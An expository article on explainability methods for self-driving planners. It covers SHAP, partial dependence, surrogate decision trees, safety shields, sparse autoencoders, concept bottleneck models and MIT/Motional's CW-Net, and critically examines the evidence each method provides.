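Suppose a tailgater raises a planner's speed by 5 km/h in every motorway scene and lowers it by 5 km/h in every town scene. If an engineer averages the effect over equal numbers of motorway and town scenes, the mean is 0, and the planner appears to ignore tailgaters. The mean absolute effect is 5 km/h, which shows that tailgaters matter, but the engineer has to average the motorway and town scenes separately to see that the planner responds to them in opposite ways.

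The choice of scenes also affects the result. If 80% of the scenes come from motorways, the mean effect becomes +3 km/h, although the planner is the same. Rare events also add little to the average. A pedestrian in the road might cut the speed by 50 km/h, but if this happens in only one scene in a hundred and pedestrians have no effect in the others, the mean absolute effect is 0.5 km/h, a tenth of the tailgater's.

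*Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024) shows a sensible way to choose situations. It explains a program that learned to steer a simulated bicycle along a path. The researchers recorded the program's inputs on a slalom, so that left and right curves counted equally, and ranked the inputs by mean absolute SHAP value. With signed averages, an input that steers the bicycle left in one curve and right in the next could have scored close to zero.

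The engineer must also decide which output to explain. Beechey and colleagues distinguish an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. The feature that matters most to a prediction may have no effect on the driving. In their road-sign example, the distance does not influence a car that follows only the directions, but it would help someone predict how the journey will go.

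### A car-following agent and 796 merging drivers

*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes a study in which Cui and colleagues applied SHAP to a car-following agent. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for driving fast, keeping a safe distance and avoiding collisions. Its five inputs were the gap to the car in front and the forward and sideways speeds of both cars. From these it chose one of three actions, "slower", "idle" (keep the current speed) or "faster".

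For all three actions, the agent's own forward speed, the gap and the front car's forward speed had the most influence on average. The two sideways speeds had little influence. Atakishiyev and colleagues therefore suggest that developers could remove the sideways speeds from the inputs to simplify the model.

Removing the sideways speeds from the agent's inputs would be risky on this evidence alone. While two cars follow each other in a lane, these speeds stay close to zero, so they can hardly affect an average, even if the agent would respond strongly to larger values. They might matter a lot when the front car swerves around something in the road. An engineer would need to test the agent in such scenes before removing these inputs.

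Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *On Trustworthy Decision-Making Process of Human Drivers*, applied SHAP to a model of human drivers rather than an automated car. They extracted 796 on-ramp merges from recordings of a congested Chinese highway. They trained an LSTM, a type of network that carries information forward from earlier moments, on 80% of the merges and tested it on the rest. Its six inputs were the merging car's forward and sideways speeds, and its distance from, and speed relative to, the cars ahead and behind in the lane it was joining. The output was the distance left to the end of the ramp.

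Wang and colleagues averaged the SHAP values at the start, middle and end of each decision, taking the end to be when the car's centre crossed the lane boundary. At the start, the merging car's own two speeds had the most influence. In the middle and at the end, its speed relative to the car ahead was also among the most influential factors. The researchers interpret these values as showing what the drivers paid attention to, and argue from how the values changed that drivers become less uncertain about the surrounding traffic as they merge.

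The scores are weak evidence about the drivers' attention because SHAP explains the network, which only imitates the drivers' movements. The choice of output weakens the evidence further, because a car's distance from the end of the ramp depends on how fast it has been moving, wherever its driver is looking. Speed would probably rank highly even for a driver who watched only the mirrors. In Beechey and colleagues' terms, the study comes closer to explaining a prediction than to explaining behaviour. It also does not show how an automated planner merges, even one trained on the same recordings.

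### Partial dependence

A ranking shows that the gap to the car in front matters, but not how short it has to be before the planner slows down. Partial dependence fills this gap in the explanation. The engineer takes *n* recorded scenes, sets the gap to 10 metres in all of them, runs the planner on each and averages the speeds it chooses. Repeating this for 20 metres, 30 metres and so on produces a curve:

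$$\mathrm{PD}_j(v)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}f\bigl(v,\;x^{(s)}_{-j}\bigr)$$

Here *v* is the value the engineer gives to feature *j*, and $x^{(s)}_{-j}$ stands for all the other features of scene *s*, which stay unchanged.

An average can hide differences between scenes, as the earlier example of the speeding car shows. If its eight combinations of fast traffic, tailgater and hidden sign are equally common, the planner drives 5.5 km/h above the limit on average without a tailgater and 8.25 km/h above it with one. The difference is 2.75 km/h, but the tailgater adds nothing in two of the four pairs of scenes, and 4 and 7 km/h in the other two. For the planner that speeds up on motorways and slows down in town, the partial dependence on the tailgater would be flat.

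Engineers can avoid this with an individual conditional expectation plot, which draws a separate line for each scene. The motorway lines would then rise and the town lines would fall. With thousands of scenes, the lines overlap too much to read, so the engineer has to group the scenes and needs some idea of which grouping matters.

Like SHAP's marginal average, partial dependence includes the planner's reactions to scenes that almost never occur, such as a 2-metre gap at 130 km/h. A related method, accumulated local effects, keeps the scenes realistic by changing the gap only slightly, and only in scenes where it was already close to the value in question. It then adds up the resulting changes in speed from one gap value to the next. Opposite effects can still cancel out.

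This kind of method is well suited to checking whether Tesla's Robotaxis speed in school zones. An engineer could run the planner on thousands of scenes with the school zone active and inactive, and compare its speed with the posted limit each time. This is easy if "school zone active" is one of the planner's inputs. For an end-to-end network that reads the sign from camera images, the engineer would have to edit every image.

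### Copying the policy with a decision tree

A curve covers one or two features at a time. A surrogate decision tree attempts to describe the whole policy as a series of yes-or-no questions, for example whether the gap is under 20 metres and then whether the left lane is free. The engineer records many situations together with the planner's action in each, and trains the tree to give the same actions. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of situations in which the tree *g* agrees with the planner *f*:

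$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[g(x^{(s)})=f(x^{(s)})\bigr]$$

High overall fidelity can hide errors on rare actions. Suppose a policy makes 10,000 decisions and changes lanes in 100 of them. A tree that never changes lanes matches the other 9,900 decisions, so its fidelity is 99%. Measuring fidelity separately for each action reveals the errors, because the tree scores 100% for staying in lane and 0% for changing lanes.

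Small mistakes can also grow when the tree itself drives. A planner that keeps well clear of the kerb provides no examples of what to do near it. If the tree makes a small mistake and drifts towards the kerb, it enters a situation its training examples don't cover and is likely to make a larger mistake. Even if the tree agrees with the planner on 99% of decisions, it makes a different decision every ten seconds, on average, when the planner decides ten times a second.

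VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), addresses both problems:

1. The original policy drives in a simulator, and the first tree learns from its decisions.
2. The tree drives, and the method records what the original policy would have done in every situation the tree gets into.
3. A new tree learns from all the examples so far, with more weight on situations where the choice of action matters most.
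4. The method repeats the last two steps and keeps the tree that performs best.

The weight of a situation *s* is

$$w(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

where *Q(s, a)* estimates the total future reward after action *a*. The weight is small on an empty road, where any reasonable action will do, and large just before a collision. If a wrong choice costs 50 times as much in the 100 lane-change decisions as in the other 9,900, the lane changes carry 5,000 of 14,900 units of weight. The tree that never changes lanes then loses a third of the available marks instead of 1%.

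This helps only with lane changes that matter to the reward. If the policy often changes lanes for a marginal gain in speed, the tree may still omit those manoeuvres, which may be the ones that puzzle passengers. VIPER also needs *Q* values. Many reinforcement-learning policies calculate them, but a planner that outputs only a trajectory does not, so an engineer would have to estimate them separately.

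*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Shapley Values* describes another way to turn a learned policy into a readable one. It groups situations by their Shapley values, finds the boundaries between the regions where the policy takes different actions, and expresses those boundaries in terms of the original inputs. The readable policies perform stably compared with the originals, but they may still make different decisions. For example, a car that overtakes a lorry and a car that waits for it to turn off may arrive equally safely and quickly. If the original policy overtakes and the readable one waits, the readable policy cannot explain the original's lane change.

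### Small trees for a safety filter

A tree can be both small and exact if it has less to explain. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built such trees for a shield, a safety filter that removes dangerous actions before a learned policy makes its choice. The shield works from a simplified model of the traffic. For action *a* in situation *s*, it calculates the risk of breaking a safety rule within *h* steps:

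$$\mathrm{risk}(s,a,h)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mathrm{risk}(s',h-1)$$

*P* is the probability that the action leads to situation *s′*, and the last term is the lowest risk the car could achieve from there. The shield allows an action if its risk is no higher than a threshold the user sets. A situation is safe if every action meets the threshold, critical if only some do, and dangerous if none does. In a dangerous situation, the shield allows only the least risky action.

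Explanations come in three layers. Suppose a car is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and someone asks why the car is not allowed to keep its speed. The first tree classifies the situation as critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away. The second shows that braking is the only safe action because the distance is under 5 metres. The third shows that if the car kept its speed, it would reach position 5, and from there it would hit the obstacle within two steps even if it braked.

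Rieder and colleagues tested the method on a simulated highway, where the car could switch lanes, accelerate, brake or do nothing. The shield enforced a distance of 20 metres and allowed no risk at all. In the two-lane version with variable speed, the trees state that the car may not switch lanes when another car is next to it in the adjacent lane. The shield itself is a table of situations and permitted actions, and the researchers compared its size with the number of nodes (questions and answers) in the trees:

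| Highway | Entries in the shield | Nodes in one exact tree | Nodes in the first layer | Average nodes in a second-layer tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

The layers help most in the harder cases. On the two-lane highway with variable speed, a reader reads a tree of 9 nodes and then one of about 33, instead of a single tree of 113.

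These trees explain the shield, not the learned policy. If the car stays behind a lorry because another car is alongside, the tree gives the reason. If the next lane is free, the shield permits both staying and switching, and the tree can show only that both were allowed, not why the policy chose one of them.

Knowing what a car will never do is still useful, and it is easier to guarantee than what the car will do. The guarantee depends on the simplified traffic model and on the car detecting its neighbour. The trees are small partly because people supplied helpful measurements, such as the distance to the nearest car in a lane. It is also unknown whether people understand the trees, since Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by the number of nodes and left a user study for later.

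### Showing selected clips

A behaviour summary shows a person short clips of the policy in action instead of describing its rule. The policy's inputs don't have to be readable, so the method works as easily on an end-to-end network as on a planner with five numbers as input, but it is difficult to choose which clips to show.

Moments picked at random mostly show uneventful driving. If a policy changes lanes in 1% of its decisions, ten random moments have a 90% chance of containing no lane change. HIGHLIGHTS (Amir and Amir, 2018) instead selects the situations where the best and worst actions differ most in expected reward, the same quantity that VIPER uses as a weight. It also includes the moments before and after each situation so that the viewer can follow what happens.

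This selection can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a car brakes sharply in 20 of 10,000 decisions, and these are the 20 with the most at stake. A summary of the top ten would show only sharp braking, and a viewer might expect the car to brake this way often, although it does so in 0.2% of decisions. A version of HIGHLIGHTS avoids near-duplicates by requiring the clips to differ. Labelling each clip with how often such a situation occurs would also help.

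Clips show what the policy does, but viewers have to infer why. If a clip shows a car waiting at a crossing, the car may be waiting for the pedestrian, the red light or the stopped car in front, and viewers cannot tell which from that clip alone. Pairs of clips that differ in only one of these would be more informative, but an engineer could make them only in a simulator or by editing the video. User tests are needed to check whether viewers can predict what the car will do better after watching the clips.

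### Concept directions inside the network

With access to a network's activations, an engineer can ask about a category that people understand, such as "cyclist", even if it is not one of the network's inputs. TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, starts from two sets of images, one with cyclists and one of random scenes. The engineer records the activations *h* of one layer for each image and trains a simple classifier to separate the two sets. The direction *v* that points from the random scenes towards the cyclists is the concept direction. The method then measures how an output *f*, such as the planned braking, would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction:

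$$S(x)=\nabla_h f(h(x))\cdot v,\qquad \mathrm{TCAV}=\frac{\text{number of scenes with }S(x)>0}{\text{number of scenes}}$$

A score of 0.9 means that moving towards "cyclist" would increase braking in 90% of the scenes. Because the score is an average, it can hide a pattern. If a planner speeds up for tailgaters on motorways and slows down for them in town, "tailgater" would score 0.5 over equal numbers of motorway and town scenes, the same as a concept with no consistent effect. The direction can also represent something other than the concept it is named after. If most of the cyclist photographs come from city streets, the classifier may have found the direction for "city".

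In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) went further and used such directions to change a model's output. They studied three networks that forecast the movements of road users. Simple classifiers trained on the networks' internal activations could tell fast from slow, accelerating from braking and left turns from right turns with high accuracy. Taş and Wagner then subtracted the activations for opposite extremes, such as slow from fast, and extracted the main direction of the differences. Adding a multiple of this speed direction to the activations for a new scene changed the forecast accordingly, and the forecast path remained feasible.

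Because one direction works across many scenes, this is a global finding about how the network represents speed. It is also stronger evidence than a classifier alone could provide, since a network may contain information it never uses. But these networks predict what road users will do and do not choose the car's own path, so engineers would have to repeat the experiment on a planner to learn what makes the car itself speed up.

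### Sparse autoencoders

To find a concept direction, someone has to think of the concept first. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without being given any names. It addresses a common obstacle, which is that a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder is a small additional network that converts a layer's activations *x* into a list *z* in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs *x* from the list:

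$$z=\mathrm{TopK}(Ex),\qquad \hat{x}=Dz,\qquad \text{training minimises }\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$$

*E* and *D* are learned tables of numbers, and TopK keeps only the *k* largest entries. Because only a few entries are kept for each scene, each one tends to specialise. People call these entries features and try to name each one from the scenes that activate it most.

In the planner that Gagvani and colleagues built from Waymo's driving data, many features became active together in four groups. Two groups corresponded to left and right turns, one to heading straight ahead while slow or stopped, and one to heading straight ahead fast. Assigning each scene to its most active group identified the intended route (straight, left or right) with 98.3% accuracy, although the researchers had not used the route to form the groups.

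This is less surprising than it sounds, because the planner receives the intended route as an input. The accuracy was 99.8% for driving straight, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns. These figures imply that between 78% and 89% of the scenes involved driving straight, so always guessing "straight" would have been right that often. The researchers also varied the image, the route and the car's recent motion separately. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its combinations with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. About two-thirds of the variation therefore didn't depend on the image, at least for the routes and motions they tried.

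Motzkus and Bernhard found that several features of the planner GTRS responded to a car ahead, and that these features influenced every score the planner uses to compare trajectories, including the one for obeying traffic lights. A plausible reason is that a car close in front often means a queue at a junction. A global explanation should produce findings like this, which engineers can use to decide what to test next, in this case how the planner responds to red lights with no car in front.

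The researchers also caution that an exhaustive dictionary with a clear meaning for every feature is generally not feasible. Even a very good reconstruction can alter the driving, so that an explanation of the reconstructed planner describes a slightly different planner from the original. Their chosen autoencoder had 256 features and preserved 99.5% of the variance in the activations, yet inserting it into GTRS lowered a combined driving score from 0.524 to 0.496. One with 128 features preserved 98.1% and lowered the score to 0.418, while a larger one raised it to 0.552.

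Switching off three features in the reconstructed planner raised its score to 0.593. The car stayed on the drivable area more often and caused fewer collisions, but its progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538. Motzkus and Bernhard chose these features for their effects on the planner's scores, not for their meaning. The experiment shows that the features affect the driving and that engineers can improve a planner without fully understanding it.

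In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well such features match everyday categories. They studied three driving world models, which predict both how a scene will develop and what the car should do. They used software to label roads, vehicles and traffic lights in 300 camera images, then measured how closely the best single feature for each category covered the labelled area. A score of 1 would mean a perfect match.

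An ordinary sparse autoencoder averaged 0.24. The researchers' own method, which uses small groups of directions as features and takes neighbouring parts of the image into account, averaged 0.35. Its average was raised by roads, which scored 0.67, while cars, large vehicles and traffic lights together averaged about 0.24. A feature named "traffic light" on the basis of its ten strongest examples may therefore miss many traffic lights or respond to other things. Better reconstruction did not guarantee clearer features. One type of autoencoder preserved slightly less of the activations than the ordinary one (66.8% against 68.0%) but matched the labels better overall.

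Tao and colleagues also prevented simulated collisions in two scenes by strengthening a feature associated with the rear of cars in one and removing a road feature in the other. They selected both scenes and searched for interventions that worked. The changes were 10.3 and 2.5 times as large as the original activations, so the results show that the features can affect the plan, but not that they normally do.

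### Why global explanations of driving are scarce

In 2024, Atakishiyev and colleagues still described global explanations of end-to-end driving as scarce. They named a single example, DeepTest, which generates altered road images to activate as many of a network's units as possible and checks for erroneous driving. DeepTest finds faults more than it describes how the network drives. Their table lists no translation of a whole network into a readable model, and neither does the 2021 overview by Zablocki and colleagues.

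The shortage is partly due to how the survey classifies studies. It describes the car-following study, which averages SHAP values over many situations, but does not count it as a global explanation. The survey also predates the 2026 work on sparse autoencoders in planners.

A more basic reason is that most global methods need inputs that mean the same thing in every scene. The gap to the car in front meets this requirement, but a pixel may show a lorry in one image and sky in the next, so its average importance describes neither. A surrogate tree that split on whether one pixel was darker than another would be no easier to read than the network. Engineers can use detected objects as inputs, but the explanation then covers only the information about the scene that those objects capture.

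Scale is another obstacle. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (Hickling, Zenati and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier review in which Wells and Bednarz examined 25 papers. They concluded that most demonstrations used simplistic models or did not scale up, that there was little testing, and that the explanations gave people too much information. Fixing the first problem would worsen the last, because explaining a more realistic policy in full would take even more information.

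### Can a readable account be accurate?

Adding a third lane to the variable-speed highway shield made it 65 times larger but made the exact tree only five times larger, because the same few rules cover many situations. A large driving network may contain similar regularities. Most driving consists of staying in a lane at a suitable distance from the vehicle ahead, and a short description could capture that well.

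Yet the exact tree for three lanes has 555 nodes, even though it covers only a safety rule in a simplified world with perfect knowledge of the other cars. A network that plans from camera images must also handle glare, roadworks and half-hidden cyclists. If a small tree matched the network in all these situations, the manufacturer could install the tree instead. Where the network drives better than any small tree, its decisions must sometimes differ from the tree's, probably in the unusual situations that people most want explained.

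A readable account can be accurate if it claims less, for example by covering only motorway lane changes or only what the car will never do. An engineer can then test it by writing down its predictions for scenes not used to create it, running the planner on those scenes, and reporting the failures separately for each manoeuvre. For the policy that changed lanes 100 times in 10,000 decisions, "correct for 80 of the 100 lane changes, with 40 false alarms" is far more informative than an overall fidelity of 99.4%.

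## Can a planner be made to decide through concepts people understand?

A small decision tree that imitates a driving network will sometimes produce a different output, and an engineer has to find out when this happens. The alternative is to change the planner itself so that its decisions depend on concepts people understand, such as whether it detects a stopped vehicle ahead.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

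Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that when a decision can do serious harm, developers should use a model people can understand instead of explaining one they cannot.

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a surrogate model that approximates the original black box. A surrogate has to be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user doesn't know which.

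A surrogate model that almost always agrees with the original can still be unfaithful, because it may rely on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the tool's scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may instead depend on age and criminal history, which correlate with race. A surrogate for a planner could likewise predict braking from brake lights that the planner ignores.

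This argument is weaker against methods that query the planner directly. When an engineer deletes a tailgater from a simulated scene and the planner drives 7 km/h slower, the engineer has observed the planner itself, not an imitation of it. Rudin separately objects that counterfactual explanations don't help people combine a model's output with facts the model never received.

Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models have to be less accurate. Three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest in Broward County, Florida, about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. When Rudin's team worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of the algorithms they tried differed by at most 1%. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors significantly improved the predictions.

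Rudin expects such results on theoretical grounds, because limited data rarely singles out one best model. Many different models fit the data about equally well. Rudin calls this group a Rashomon set, and the larger and more varied it is, the more likely it is to include a readable model.

All of these examples use data in which each entry already means something, like a person's age, unlike a camera pixel. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages with images, and recommends prototype networks for them. These networks learn typical parts of training images, such as the head of a blue jay. To name the bird in a new photograph, the network measures how closely parts of the photograph resemble these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities. Because the network decides using these similarities, nobody has to reconstruct its reasoning afterwards. So far, prototype networks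 have been about as accurate as the networks they were derived from.

A planner could also use prototypes, for example by comparing the current scene with stored scenes in which a car should brake. A passenger who saw the closest match would still have to guess what made the two scenes similar, and named concepts reduce that guesswork.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model, a design that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, has to express its input as a list of named concepts before it can produce an output. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes it as two networks in a row:

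$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

In the simplest version, *g* turns the input *x*, such as a camera image, into a score between 0 and 1 for each concept, and *f* sees only those scores when it produces the output *ŷ*. The training examples need a correct output *y* and correct concept labels *c*. Developers can train the two networks separately or together. If they train them together, they minimise a weighted sum of the errors in both:

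$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}}(\hat y,y)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}(\hat c,c)$$

People can also correct such a model while it runs. If a planner gives "close to cyclist" a score of 0.1 when the car is beside a cyclist, an engineer can set the score to 1 and see whether the car slows down. Espinosa Zarlenga treats this as a test of whether the model uses its concepts as an expert would. If correct concept values don't improve the output, the concepts may have little influence on it.

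The main difficulty is choosing the list of concepts. A list is complete if the input adds no useful information once all the concepts are known, which Espinosa Zarlenga writes as $I(Y;X\mid C)\approx 0$. Few real lists are close to complete, and a planner with no concept for an approaching ambulance would have to respond to it through some other concept or ignore it.

Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Driving Through the Concept Gridlock*, applied the idea to driving. Their network learns a layer of readable concepts from sequences of road scenes and uses it to predict the vehicle's control commands.

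### How CW-Net works

The Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, adds a concept bottleneck to an existing planner. Eoin Kenny and colleagues, from MIT and the automated-driving company Motional, published it in *Nature* on 2 September 2026.

Their original planner considers a set *T* of candidate trajectories. An encoder *E* converts the scene *s* and a candidate τ into activations, and a reward layer *R* turns these into a single number. The planner picks the candidate with the highest reward:

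$$\tau^*=\arg\max_{\tau\in T}R\bigl(E(s,\tau)\bigr)$$

CW-Net freezes the encoder, so its learned numbers stay as they were. It then adds a concept classifier *C* and replaces the old reward layer with a new one, *R′*:

$$\tau^*=\arg\max_{\tau\in T}R'\bigl(C(E(s,\tau))\bigr)$$

The concept scores have to depend on the candidate as well as the scene. If they described only the scene, every candidate would get the same reward and the planner could not choose between them.

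The classifier learns from scenes labelled with concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". According to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the team used 130 million examples, with several labelled concepts in each scene. The new reward layer learns to make the same choices as the original planner, so nobody has to label the best trajectory, but the wrapped planner also learns to repeat the original's mistakes.

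An invented example with two candidates shows how the choice works. Suppose *R′* multiplies each concept score by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

| Concept | Weight | Score if the car keeps its speed | Score if the car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near parked vehicles | −1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Approaching stopped vehicle | −4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Driving slowly | −1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| **Reward** | | **−3.4** | **−2.5** |

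The car brakes because braking has the higher reward, −2.5. The choice depends on the score for "approaching stopped vehicle". If that score had been 0.2 for keeping speed, the reward for keeping speed would have been −1.8, and the car would have kept its speed. The highest concept score, 0.9 for parked vehicles, has no effect on the choice because it is the same for both candidates. A display that listed only the highest scores would have drawn the driver's attention to the parked vehicles.

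### Driving performance and concept accuracy

In the preprint of the *Nature* paper, adding CW-Net changed the planner's driving metrics by less than 1%. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's account of the published study, Tomov (2026) also reports a difference of less than 1%, but in a comparison with leading driving algorithms.

Rudin proposes that governments could forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally good interpretable model exists. Under such a rule, a result like this would count against the unwrapped planner. But averages can hide rare differences, so a regulator would also want to see where the two planners choose differently.

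The concept classifier performed much worse. The preprint reports 54% accuracy, 23% precision and 77% recall. It found about three-quarters of the concepts labelled as present, but more than three-quarters of the concepts it reported did not match the labels.

If the three figures come from one pooled count, they imply that a concept was present in about 16% of cases and that the classifier flagged it in about 55%. Always answering "absent" would then have given 84% accuracy. Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct detections of concepts missing from the labels. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the supplementary results of the *Nature* version also contain classification errors.

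A wrong concept can still faithfully explain a planner's decision. If the planner brakes on an empty road because it registers a stopped vehicle, "approaching stopped vehicle" misdescribes the road but correctly explains the braking. An engineer looking for faults would want to see that explanation.

### Three cases on the road

The preprint describes three situations with a real car, involving parked vehicles, a traffic cone and a cyclist. Tomov says the team used an earlier, experimental planner with notable gaps.

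In one case, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. Tomov describes this as a hallucination that came from the planner's training data.

Anyone can test the effect of the cone by removing it, without access to the network. That test ruled out the cone but could not suggest another cause. The concept display did suggest one. To confirm that cause, an engineer could set the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero for every candidate and check whether the car drives on. It is harder to find out what made the score high. It could be a shadow, a kerb or the layout of the track, and the concept's name doesn't indicate which.

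In the cyclist case, the car consistently stopped as it approached a cyclist, so the driver believed the planner had responded to the cyclist. But the score for "close to cyclist" was low. The Rundown explains that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the team had not configured the experimental planner to receive information about cyclists. MIT AeroAstro reports that the planner chose a trajectory that would have led to a collision, and that emergency braking stopped the car.

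The low score did not prove any of this. It could have been an ordinary miss, since a classifier with 77% recall misses nearly a quarter of the concepts it should report. Later analysis established that the backup system had braked, but the driver had to decide what to do before then. Tomov reports that the driver became more cautious around the cyclist after noticing the score, which was the right response to a doubtful signal.

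These cases show that a concept display can correct a mistaken belief about the car, but they cannot show how often it would create one. That is a real risk when most of the displayed concepts do not match the labels.

### What the online studies measured

In an online study for the preprint, the team measured how strongly 120 people agreed with a wrong mental model of the car, such as the belief that it was stopping for the cone. Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them.

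The Rundown describes two online studies in the *Nature* version. One involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. The other analysed 99 participants who had passed attention checks, and compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. Using that information instead of a blank screen helps separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of having any display. The researchers report that explanations helped participants predict the car's behaviour, including during surprising events in the larger study.

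A person was driving the car in the public-road recordings made for that second study. The concepts could therefore reflect what the planner detected in the scene, but they could not explain why the car moved as it did. Good predictions in this study are stronger evidence that the concepts helped people follow the traffic situation than that people understood the planner.

According to The Rundown, the team describes CW-Net on its project page as a proof of concept and reports that drivers needed time to interpret the displayed probabilities. It is unknown whether the explanations reduce crashes.

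### How far the causal claim reaches

Tomov calls CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because the planner's final stage acts only on the concepts. The formula supports this for the reward, since the concepts are the only input to *R′*. This is a stronger guarantee than a heat map or a surrogate tree provides, but it covers only one step of the car's decision.

The concept scores don't determine which candidate trajectories the planner produces. If none of the candidates stays in the current lane, the car will change lanes whatever the scores are. A passenger might then see "approaching stopped vehicle" and mistake it for the reason. The scores don't control fixed rules or backup systems either, as the cyclist case shows.

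The guarantee also depends on the architecture. One of the road cases used a variant of CW-Net, and researchers have to check separately whether a variant's reward depends only on the concepts.

MIT AeroAstro writes that CW-Net works "without altering the original deep learning model". This is true of the encoder, but the wrapped planner has a new reward layer. CW-Net's explanations are faithful to the car's driving only if the wrapped planner controls the car. If a company let the original planner drive and ran CW-Net beside it to produce explanations, CW-Net would be an imitation of the kind Rudin criticises, and its explanations would be wrong whenever the two planners disagreed.

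Tomov goes further and writes that if the car brakes, a particular concept triggered it and CW-Net can identify which one. But in general, the reward depends on all the scores together. In the invented example, an engineer has to compare the scores for both candidates and multiply the differences by the weights to find the concept that mattered. If *R′* were a network with several layers, the engineer would need a method such as Shapley values to divide the credit among the concepts. With a few dozen concepts as inputs, the resulting explanation would still be far easier to read than one in pixels.

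### Scores that carry more than their names

Even the link between concepts and reward may be harder to interpret than it looks, because a concept score can contain information unrelated to the concept, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose "close to cyclist" scores 0.31 on dry roads and 0.32 on wet ones when no cyclist is near. A driver would overlook this difference, but the reward layer could use it to favor braking earlier in the rain. The explanation would then omit the wet road, which was the real reason for braking earlier, even though the reward depended only on the concepts.

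*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that even accurate concepts can leak, and that leakage is hard to detect because it does not directly affect a model's performance. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models with similar accuracy but different amounts of leakage. It also measures leakage between concepts, for instance when the score for "close to cyclist" contains information about a stopped vehicle.

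*CBM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for concept bottlenecks, measures the leakage of concept *i* as

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\;\frac{I(\hat c_i,y)}{H(y)}-\frac{I(c_i,y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

*H(y)* is the uncertainty about the output, and *I* is how much knowing the score $\hat c_i$ or the true label $c_i$ reduces that uncertainty. If the true answer to "is a cyclist close?" removed 10% of the uncertainty about what a planner will do, and the planner's score for that concept removed 25%, the leakage would be 0.15.

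*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a more drastic test. It shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that they carry no information about the image or the correct answer, and retrains each model. If a model relies on its concepts, its accuracy should drop to chance. Two of the four models dropped to chance or close to it, and a third leaked slightly on one dataset. The fourth, LF-CBM, stayed almost as accurate as with the correct labels, because its final layer could recover the answer from fine differences in the concept scores.

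The preprint's figures give some reason to suspect leakage in CW-Net, meaning that its concept scores contain useful information that the concepts' names do not describe. The concepts often did not match their labels, yet a planner that chose by them drove almost as well as the original. This could also happen without leakage. The candidates may all have been reasonable, so that the choice between them mattered little, or the scores may have ranked scenes well even though the cut-off for reporting a concept was too low.

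Shuffling the labels and retraining CW-Net would help decide between these explanations. An easier check would be to round every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the reward layer. If the driving stayed the same, fine differences in the scores could not have mattered much. If it got worse, the planner had been using those differences, although some of the lost information would be legitimate, such as the degree of certainty that a cyclist was close.

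Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is desirable because, without it, models with incomplete concept lists are too inaccurate to use. In a bird-identification task with only 22 concepts, a strict bottleneck was right 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 additional unnamed values, whose training also rewarded correct answers when every concept had its true value, was right 73.3% of the time. It still used the named concepts much as the strict model did. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most important inputs for each species, about as many as two strict models that differed only in their random starting point.

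This is a good argument for letting a planner use information beyond its concept list, since ignoring an ambulance is worse than giving an incomplete explanation. It is less reassuring for an investigator, because the listed concepts may explain only part of a decision. Espinosa Zarlenga maintains that a partial explanation is still useful, which is true if people know it is partial. A driver who reads "approaching stopped vehicle" on a display can't tell whether that concept accounts for nearly all of the braking or only a little of it. Engineers could estimate the share by running the planner without the information outside its concept list.

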